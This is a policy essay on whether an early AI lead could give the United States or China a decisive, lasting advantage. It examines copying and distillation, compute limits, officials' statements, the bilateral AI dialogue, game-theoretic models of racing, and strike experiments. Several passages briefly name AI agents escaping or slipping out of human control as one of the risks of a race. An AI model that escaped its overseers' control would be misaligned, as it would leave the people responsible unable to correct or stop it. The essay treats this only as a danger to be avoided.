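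Published research and open-weight models make some theft unnecessary. So does distillation, in which a follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Distillation costs much less than developing the same skills independently, but it works only while the leader lets people use the model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That would make sense, because an imitator can learn little about attacks from a model that refuses to help with them.

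Followers can also hire the people who made the advance. Liang Mong-song, once a senior research manager at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, helped its competitor Samsung catch up and later became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Experienced staff know which ideas failed, and published papers rarely include that information.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. It advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The advice assumes that the country in second place could still recover. It also gives Chinese officials a reason to guard their laboratories more closely, and they could easily plan to copy American technology in the same way.

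Copying can speed up the leader as well as the follower. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can enter a self-amplifying phase even if no organisation could do so alone. A country that cut itself off to protect its lead might therefore slow its own progress. Staying open would speed up its progress, but also that of its rivals.

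### What keeps them behind

Computing power is probably the hardest advantage to copy, because data centres, unlike software, can't be downloaded. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that never directly shaped a product. A country that stole the finished model would not have the computing power to run all the experiments needed for the next one.

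Some algorithms also help a country more if it has more chips. Another estimate is that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year on the biggest projects but by only 1.5 on small ones. At those rates, efficiency would grow nearly 16 times over three years in a country with enormous data centres and about 3.4 times in one limited to small machines, even if both had the same algorithms.

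This shortage of computing could make a sudden, runaway lead less plausible but a modest one more durable. If researchers need more chips for every new experiment, an intelligence explosion is less likely, because millions of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. A lead that rests on chips and power stations would also be harder to steal than one that rests on an idea.

A company can preserve its lead by keeping its best model secret, so that rivals can't distil it, but it then loses the revenue that would pay for more chips and the experience it would gain from customers. In Sytsma's simulations, revenue and experience are two of the ways a lead grows. Automated research would weaken this trade-off, since a company could benefit from a secret model by using it to build the next one.

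### From a better model to a stronger country

Even a lead that survives copying is an advantage only if the leader can use it. CNAS stresses that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other. It would have to apply AGI to valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which may sometimes be impossible. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval. The last two could easily leave the leader weaker than before.

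Armed forces have often been slow to exploit inventions. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier at the end of the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies learned to fight with carriers on a much larger scale. Established powers can be at a disadvantage when an innovation threatens the units and careers on which their forces depend.

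Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, usually over decades, than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools more widely and became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this partly to America's larger supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

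If adoption matters most, the American lead in models may be less valuable than it looks. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) reports that a panel on competition with China concluded that the United States led in models, computing and investment but lagged in adoption and public trust. If China does well as a fast follower, it could be months behind in developing models but ahead in using them in industry. So far, most companies have gained little from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

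AI could shorten these delays, but not by much unless it speeds up the slow stages as well as the fast ones. A weapon might need three years of design, then seven years of testing, factory building and training. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes 7.3 years instead of ten. If AI also halves the time the other stages take, the programme still takes 3.8 years. In that time, a follower only months behind could steal the design, copy it or prepare a defence.

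An attacker can use a new cyber tool almost as soon as it works, so the lag AISI measures in cyber capabilities reflects a gap in usable power more closely than a lag in general knowledge or reasoning would. The attacker still needs access to the target and some confidence about what will happen. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike also apply to cyberattacks.

Fearon's example of a successful innovation, Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, also shows that a country can win with weapons it did not invent. Azerbaijan bought its most effective drones from Turkey and Israel. It won because it had them in service and knew how to use them, while Armenia had not prepared an adequate defence.

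### Signs that a lead was becoming permanent

For a lead to become permanent, the capability gap between the leader's systems and its followers' would first have to widen, though the followers could remain the same number of months behind. The gap would widen over several generations of models, on both private and public tests, and with unreleased models included. A single large jump would be weak evidence of a permanent lead, because followers have matched such jumps before.

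Measures of research inside the leading companies would be another sign of whether a lead would last. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much computing they spend on experiments and on AI researchers, and how much AI contributes to new discoveries. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, the intervals between improvements. If each new model raised research productivity by more than the last, and these intervals kept shrinking, the leader's lead would be growing even before the public saw better products.

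An early lead would also be more likely to last if followers could no longer catch up by copying. If a follower obtained a leading model or trained on its outputs and still fell further behind, it would be short of chips or research capacity, which are harder to acquire. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly each side puts AI to use, how much it invests in hardware and how much its systems improve through use. A lead would become militarily decisive only if those gains then reached forces in the field and the rival's countermeasures started to fail.

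This evidence is unlikely to show in time whether an early lead would last. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because what happens next depends on returns that nobody has observed yet. Sytsma finds that a follower can do most while the gap is still small, and that its actions make little difference once an explosion is established. His model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control, so it may exaggerate how quickly a lead becomes irreversible. But a government that accepted his result would have to act before it could know whether the lead was permanent.

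## What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

Governments may have to act before they know whether a lead in AI will last, so their decisions depend on what they already believe. American leaders have often said that the United States must win the AI race, but few have said that the winner would permanently dominate everyone else. Chinese leaders talk less about winning, and their plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy.

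### What American officials have claimed

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made the boldest proposal. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The scale of that effort suggests the commission expected more than an ordinary commercial lead. But the commission only advises Congress, and its recommendation did not specify what the winner could do to the loser. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit new technology can often shift the balance of power, which is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's.

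Some officials in the Biden administration seem to have come closer to believing in a decisive first-mover advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the administration grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Popular ideas in Washington at the time were that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas partly explain why the administration tried so hard to keep advanced chips from China. But it had imposed its first broad controls a month before ChatGPT appeared, and had given more ordinary reasons for them, such as slowing China's military modernisation.

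The Trump administration has talked more about winning and less about AGI. It called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and opened it by declaring that the United States was competing for "global dominance" in AI. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is closer to seeking market share than to disarming a rival. Trump also wrote that the country must "achieve and maintain" its dominance, which implies that it could lose its lead.

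A month later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the idea of a decisive breakthrough. He wrote that people had wrongly expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, when the best models were clustering at similar levels. Yet an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief criticises the same Action Plan for assuming a decisive race with China, much like the race for the atomic bomb. Chinese officials could read the plan the same way as this American critic.

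Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 called for a research platform at the Department of Energy that would train AI on government scientific data to speed up work in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and again described a race for technological dominance, but he didn't order anyone to build AGI before China.

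Trump came closest to claiming a decisive prize in September 2026, when he played down calls for an AI slowdown and declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall and colleagues). He repeated the slogan to reporters in November (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He might mean that the winner would control the loser, or only that it would be richer. The second reading fits his remark after the November summit that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

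In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that a continuing American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government could believe this without expecting the race ever to end.

American policy has also been less single-minded than the slogans. Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it build superintelligence if it were convinced that the first country to do so would rule the other. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules, moving on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting the most advanced chips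 in foreign data centres. But Bessent said that China could still buy the H200 with a licence.

### How "super intelligence" came to mean AI

By late September 2026 Trump was calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and his officials now shorten this to SI. When Bessent says the United States is ahead in "the SI race", he means the competition over AI in general, though someone who took the term in its technical sense could think he meant a much more ambitious race. Trump has used the two terms the same way in his own slogan, saying in September that whoever wins AI wins and in November that whoever wins SI wins.

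Trump wrote that Xi Jinping seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording, but continued to say "artificial intelligence" itself. How often American officials mention superintelligence is therefore a poor measure of what they expect from it.

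### What Beijing's plans emphasise

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. More recent plans put much emphasis on using AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

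Officials report progress in the same terms. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* covers a speech by an official at China's industry ministry, who said more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers now use AI and that Chinese developers have produced over 400 models of humanoid robot. But he also promised support for breakthroughs in chips and algorithms, and said the ministry would plan ahead for brain-inspired AI and for world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

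The Cipher Brief article argues that China rarely tries to have the best model, and instead competes on price, volume and speed to market with models that are "good enough". It also objects to treating Chinese AI as a single state project, because the companies earn money in different ways. Zhipu gets over 60 per cent of its revenue from services to businesses, MiniMax gets about 70 per cent from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud computing services.

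Some of these companies do want to reach the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips.

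Xi believes in some kind of first-mover advantage. In 2014 he said that whoever moved first in scientific and technological innovation would seize the initiative and gain the upper hand. But he was talking about technology in general, and many leaders would say the same, so the remark doesn't show that he thinks one country could use AI to disarm the others or gain a permanent economic lead over them.

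### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who argues that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

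Much of the evidence fits more than one account of what Beijing wants.

| What China is doing | If it plans to follow fast | If it plans to lead at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI through manufacturing | It expects to gain from AI whoever invents it. | Factories and robots would help it exploit a breakthrough. |
| Developing its own chips | It wants protection from American controls. | It needs computing power for the largest models. |
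| Letting companies give models away | They win users cheaply. | They attract researchers, and can stop sharing later. |
| Proposing export controls on some AI tools | It wants to prevent misuse. | It is starting to guard its best technology. |
| Announcing no national AGI programme | There isn't one. | The programme is secret, or companies are doing the work. |

The evidence about secrecy is changing. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Beijing also stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent product. These steps are far from the secrecy of a bomb programme, but they weaken one of Rendall and colleagues' reasons.

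Others think that China is already racing. Helberg said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, and the Gulf News report describes both countries as racing to develop more powerful systems. The disagreement is partly about what counts as racing. A country can compete hard over AI without trying to reach superintelligence first, and its companies can pursue superintelligence without a government decision to race. Rendall and colleagues' narrower claim, about a national effort to win, looks right on the public evidence, though the government could adopt its companies' ambitions fairly quickly.

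### How companies promoted the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the origins of the American story of a race with China. It follows that story from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, company papers, congressional hearings, government contracts and officials' careers. Lu's article for Transformer draws on the paper.

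In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the misuse of his users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors cited the same threat to ask for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

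In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". He is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he published an essay in November 2026 warning that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

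Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well have invested because he believed his forecast. Lu accepts that some advocates are sincere, while others want contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments.

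This evidence shows that companies promoted the story and often gained from it, but it is weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone. Military spending on AI could have grown because the technology improved, or because officials had their own reasons to fear China. A stronger test would look for cases in which companies warned about China and Washington ignored them. Biden's officials also used the story to justify restricting chips, while Lu finds that Trump's administration used it to justify a sharp reversal. If companies had simply persuaded Washington to adopt the policy they wanted, the two administrations would probably have agreed more about what that policy was.

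Lu is not entirely independent of the events she describes. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded some of the think tanks and congressional fellowships that, in her account, seem to have shaped Biden's policy. She discloses this, and her account of the foundation's influence is not flattering.

Rendall and colleagues place the lobbying in a longer history of groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerating foreign threats. The US Air Force did something similar during the missile gap. AI companies are in an even stronger position, because they build the systems whose power officials are trying to judge.

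### What surveys measure

Surveys tend to cover only parts of the belief. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This result supports one step in the argument that a leader could outgrow its rivals, but it does not show whether the respondents expected one country to keep the gains to itself.

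Polls of the public are less direct evidence of what leaders believe. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The question didn't separate people who believed in a decisive first-mover advantage, who would find that choice harder, from people who expected ordinary competition.

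A survey to measure this belief would have to ask what would happen to the country that came second, how long it would stay weak, and whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. It would also need to ask Americans and Chinese what they think the other side expects. Even then, the views that matter most are those of a few senior officials, who have little reason to answer candidly, especially in Beijing.

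### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's commerce ministry said the first discussion took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion.

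Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold more talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The American side described this as the inaugural meeting, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while the Chinese side described it as the next one, according to Mint.

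When a journalist asked on 8 October when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet, China's foreign ministry told him to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Taiwan's United Daily News later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. It is unclear whether they took place.

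Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but sets out no limits on military systems. Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether an officer would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to machines.

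The planned agenda deals mostly with dangers that neither government wants. In a speech described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He has also mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Cooperation on these issues could matter a great deal, but it would not require either country to give up a lead.

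Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States must stay ahead. Before the talks began, Sun Chenghao, a specialist in international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that negotiators discuss American chip exports outside the talks to improve the atmosphere. Separating the issues may be sensible diplomacy, but it means that the dialogue could succeed without affecting the competition for a decisive advantage in AI.

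Officials who handle tariffs, rather than generals and arms-control specialists, lead the talks on AI. This is weak evidence that neither government expects AI to make its nuclear deterrent ineffective soon. But the governments may have chosen these officials because the trade talks were already working, and a government with graver fears might discuss them in private.

### What each side hears

American officials have reasons to exaggerate the benefits of winning, since doing so helps them raise money and resist regulation. Chinese officials have reasons to understate their ambitions, since China depends on foreign chips and would invite tighter controls on them by announcing that it meant to build superintelligence first. The two governments could therefore hold much the same belief even though their public statements are very different.

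Such statements should do little to change an outsider's mind. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has secretly decided to race. If it has, there is, say, an 80 per cent chance that Chinese leaders would still talk mainly about applications, compared with 95 per cent if it hasn't. Hearing them talk mainly about applications should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 27 per cent.

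Actions that require a large commitment are better evidence of whether a government is racing. Suppose a racing government has a 60 per cent chance of visibly taking over private companies' chips for a national project, and a government that isn't racing has a 5 per cent chance. An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a government was racing should lower that estimate to about 15 per cent after looking for such a takeover and finding none. This works only for steps that a racing state would struggle to hide or do without.

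Leaders rarely hear each other's words in full, or without hearing other people's statements as well. Soon after China published its 2017 plan, the consulting firm Booz Allen and a Washington think tank said in a sponsored magazine article that the United States was on the brink of a contest at least as important as the space race. An official in Beijing who follows American politics will see Trump's slogan along with Wang's advertisement and Amodei's call to keep China behind, and may also know that Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. American officials hear Xi ask for human control, but they also hear analysts such as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warn that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

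Actions can also undermine reassuring words. Washington issued its new restrictions on renting chips three days before Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together on AI risks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of creating a "technological iron curtain". The restrictions have reportedly delayed some Chinese models, so American supporters could take the complaint as a sign that the policy is working. Beijing would see the same delay as evidence that the United States intends to hold China back.

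## Whether doubt would relax the competition

If belief in a decisive prize drives the race, doubt about the prize ought to slow it. RAND's model can't show whether it would, because both countries in the model estimate the prize and the danger identically. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future work could let these estimates differ. The calculations below, which are not RAND's, do so using RAND's payoffs.

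### When only one country doubts

In the earlier example, a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, and a race lowers each country's payoff by 10. Suppose one country believes in a decisive prize and sees a prize gap of 80, while the other doubts it and sees a gap of 10. For the believer, the better odds from racing are worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. This exceeds the loss of 10, so the believer races whatever its rival does.

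A doubter that values first place at 100 and second place at 90 gains only 2 from the better odds that racing brings, so it would never start a race. But once the believer races, the doubter bears the shared loss whether or not it races too. It then gets 83 by holding back and 85 by racing. It therefore joins a race that it considers a mistake, and ends up with 85 instead of the 95 it would have had if both countries had been cautious.

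A doubter would stay out if it thought racing gained it nothing. It might consider second place as good as first. Abraham and colleagues find a second-mover advantage plausible, since a lagging country can benefit from the leader's work. Or it might think hurrying wouldn't improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste could cause minor accidents, which might turn the public against AI and stall development.

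The doubter's reply also depends on RAND's assumption that one racer creates the whole danger. If a second racer added 5 to the shared loss, the doubter would gain 2 by racing and lose 5, so it would hold back. The believer would then race alone, and each country would bear a shared loss of 10 instead of 15. With these numbers, the doubter holds back whenever its own racing would add more than 2 to the shared loss.

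Some laboratory evidence suggests that this assumption matters. In an experiment in *The Costs of Conflict*, people chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more when the destruction from fighting grew with the weapons they had bought than when it was fixed.

Doubt in only one country also reduces the risk of catastrophe somewhat in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because a country that holds back might still win and prevent a catastrophe. Suppose two equally capable countries consider losing control of AI exactly as bad as a safe win is good. By the paper's formulas, a country that expects the winner to take everything races whatever its rival does. A country that thinks a safe loss is worth 90 per cent of a safe win pauses, even if its rival races. When one races and the other pauses, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent,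 compared with 15 per cent if both race. The improvement is small because the racer wins more than four times out of five.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful that doubt would relax the competition. In one version of their payoffs, a country gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage looks doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But the change is too small to achieve much, because racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and still does better if the rival races. A country with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. If the payoff for racing alone were 2, a country could hold back once it was more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too.

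Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, and their case rests more on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose a rival has a 70 per cent chance of holding back if a country does, but only a 20 per cent chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4. They take no position on whether to race against a rival certain to race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. In the RAND example, however, a believer that sees a gap of 80 is certain to race as long as it keeps its belief. The doubter's restraint could stop it only by changing its mind about the prize, or about what the doubter would do with it.

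Doubt does much more to relax the competition when both countries share it and know that they do. If both see a gap of 10, each needs to be only 20 per cent confident that the other will be cautious. But Washington and Beijing could both privately think the first-mover advantage is exaggerated and still race, because each is almost certain from the other's speeches that its rival believes in it. Announcing their doubts would help only a little, since a government that was secretly racing would say the same thing.

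### How much belief is enough

Few governments are likely to be certain whether a lead would be decisive. Suppose the prize gap is 10 if a lead turns out to be ordinary and 80 if it turns out to be decisive. A country that puts the chance of a decisive lead at *p* expects a gap of 10 + 70*p*. If the expected gap exceeds 50, which happens when *p* is above 57 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A fairly sceptical government could therefore hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

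The threshold falls quickly as the decisive prize grows.

| Prize gap if a lead is decisive | Belief needed for racing to dominate |
|---|---|
| 80 | 57% |
| 200 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

A gap of 1,000 means that losing a decisive race is a hundred times as bad as losing an ordinary one, which isn't absurd if a government is comparing the loss of its independence with the loss of some export markets. Belief also matters below the threshold, because it raises how confident a government must be of its rival's caution before it will be cautious itself. A government that gave a gap of 1,000 only a 2 per cent chance would need to be about 60 per cent confident, instead of 20 per cent.

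Acting on a small probability can be reasonable in principle. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, and a 4 per cent chance of being dominated by a hostile power is worth taking seriously. The last row of the table is more suspicious. Philosophers call the extreme version of this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. If the promised reward is large enough, the man hands over his wallet however much he doubts the promise. A government that reasoned this way would have to race for every weapon its scientists couldn't rule out.

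The calculation also counts a small chance of a decisive lead but leaves out a small chance of disaster. Suppose the shared loss from racing is usually 10, but has a 1 per cent chance of being 5,000 because everyone dies. The average loss is then about 60. With a decisive gap of 1,000, racing dominates only if the chance of a decisive lead is above 29 per cent, instead of 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. Anyone who agrees can't use a small chance of a rival's decisive advantage to justify racing while ignoring a small chance of extinction.

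RAND's model also gives governments only two options, but a real government that thought a decisive advantage was possible but unlikely could do something in between. It could pay for research, watch its rival closely and keep enough chips and engineers to speed up later. The American government's first, tiny uranium programme was something like this. A small chance of a decisive advantage is a good reason to take such precautions, but a much weaker reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe. The rival may still see the precautions as racing.

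### Doubt about the prize and doubt about the danger

So far the doubter has questioned the prize but feared the danger as much as the believer does. Someone who thinks AI will be less powerful than expected has reason to doubt both. Suppose a government concludes that AI will be only an eighth as important as it had thought. The prize gap falls from 80 to 10, and the shared loss falls from 10 to 1.25. The better odds from racing are then worth 2, still more than the shared loss, so the government races whatever its rival does, as it did before.

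RAND's model treats the danger and the prize as independent, but in practice the link between them depends on why a government doubts the prize.

| Reason for doubt | Prize gap | Shared danger | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be much less capable than expected | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Nuclear deterrence will survive | Falls | Mostly unchanged | Restraint gets easier |
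| Rivals will catch up within months | Falls | Could rise as more people get dangerous systems | Restraint probably gets easier |
| The winner will probably lose control | Falls | Rises | Restraint gets much easier |

Fearon's doubts belong in the second row. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the main threat from AGI is that individuals and small groups could use it to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and to turn people against one another. A government that accepted his whole argument would expect less from winning but would still have plenty to fear from a careless race. If it dismissed AGI as hype instead, it would also expect less from winning, but it would have less fear of hurrying.

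Sceptics who want to ease the competition therefore have reason to choose their arguments carefully. "AI is overrated" and "AI can't find every submarine" both make winning look less valuable, but the first also weakens the case for safety rules. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the argument in the last row of the table, which could persuade even people who think superintelligence would be enormously powerful.

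### What countries would still compete for

A decisive advantage is only one reason to want to be ahead. The gains from arriving first that Abraham and colleagues list include influence over technical standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage, none of which requires domination.

Economic motives are probably the least dangerous of these, because a country can do quite well in second place. If it buys its AI from abroad, it still gets better medicines and cheaper software. But companies may care about coming first much more than their governments do, since losing a market to a rival may ruin a firm while barely affecting national income. Company leaders could therefore be in a hurry without having any opinion about nuclear deterrence. Abraham and colleagues cite a report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks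 to win the race to AGI.

Ordinary military advantage is harder to share. A government confident that its submarines were safe would still want better drones and cyber weapons in a war over Taiwan. This motive is strongest between countries that already expect to fight, so doubt that AI would bring world domination would do little to weaken it. Soviet and American leaders still added thousands of warheads after doubting missile shields enough to sign the ABM Treaty.

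Prestige can also keep a race going, and it is difficult to share because the honour lies in being first. Nobody thought that the first country to land on the Moon could disarm the other, but the United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme. In 1962 President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space", and that the reason to spend so much was to beat the Soviet Union. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, after a rushed programme had overlooked serious hazards in the spacecraft.

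The Moon race was nevertheless easier to give up than a race for survival would be. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. The Soviet government didn't take up the offer, and Kennedy died two months later. He could make the offer because the worst result of sharing the prize was embarrassment. He could hardly have made it if he had thought that the Moon would give its owner control of the Earth. Doubt that AI offers a decisive prize might similarly leave countries in competition but more willing to pause or share.

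### What people do in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave pairs of strangers 1,500 yen each and put a button on each person's screen. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen and gained no money, while the other person lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press.

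*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports these results and repeats the experiment with 176 students at a Japanese university, using smaller losses. The right-hand column of the table, which is not from either study, shows how likely a person must think the other is to press for pressing to make financial sense. It assumes that if both press, each is equally likely to be first.

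| Version | Loss if struck | Share who pressed | Fear that justifies pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, both can press | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | About 50% | 18% |
| 2013, both can press, players divided into groups | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | About 30% | 18% |
| 2013, only one can press | None for the person with the button | 1 person in 26 | Not applicable |
| 2017, both can press | 500 of 1,000 yen | 19% | 33% |

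In the 2013 games, people were right to be afraid, because enough of the others pressed to make pressing the better choice, although everyone would have been richer if nobody had pressed. In 2017 the fear was mistaken on average, since only 19 per cent pressed and pressing made sense only for someone who expected at least 33 per cent to do so. Even so, 34 people paid to protect themselves.

Very few of them seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Only five of the 176 said they would be happier with a successful strike than with mutual restraint, and almost no one attacked when only one person had a button. Those who pressed the button had worried more beforehand that the other person would press theirs than those who didn't.

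These results fit the idea that a smaller loss from coming second makes people less aggressive. They don't prove it, because the later study also used less money overall, gave people half as much time and had different participants. In 2017, 30 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women pressed. This gap did not appear in the earlier study, and nobody has fully explained it.

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes a game that models an arms race over 12 rounds. In each round, two players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". A player with more rockets could pay 1.50 dollars to strike. The victim lost everything earned so far and 90 per cent of any later earnings, and could never strike back. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. Perfectly selfish and rational players would never buy a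 rocket.

In the most relevant version, players couldn't see each other's rockets. They struck much less often than when they could, presumably because they didn't know whether a strike would succeed, but they did not spend significantly less on rockets. Attacks also fell when players had to bargain with each other to earn their money, but this trade didn't necessarily prevent an arms race.

Abbink and colleagues also gave one player a head start of half a rocket, so the players could never be level, and strikes rose sharply. This is a warning about relying on doubt alone, because the players knew who was ahead and half a rocket was enough to decide the outcome. Leads in AI are much less clear, and few are as decisive.

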